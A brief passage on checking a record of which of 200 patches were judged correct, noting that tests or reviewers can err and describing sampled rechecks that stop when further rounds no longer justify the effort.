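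That record depends on the tests or people used to determine which of the 200 patches were right, and either can be wrong. The developer can recheck a sample of those results, and then a sample of the rechecks. It makes sense to stop when the mistakes another round is likely to catch no longer justify the work.
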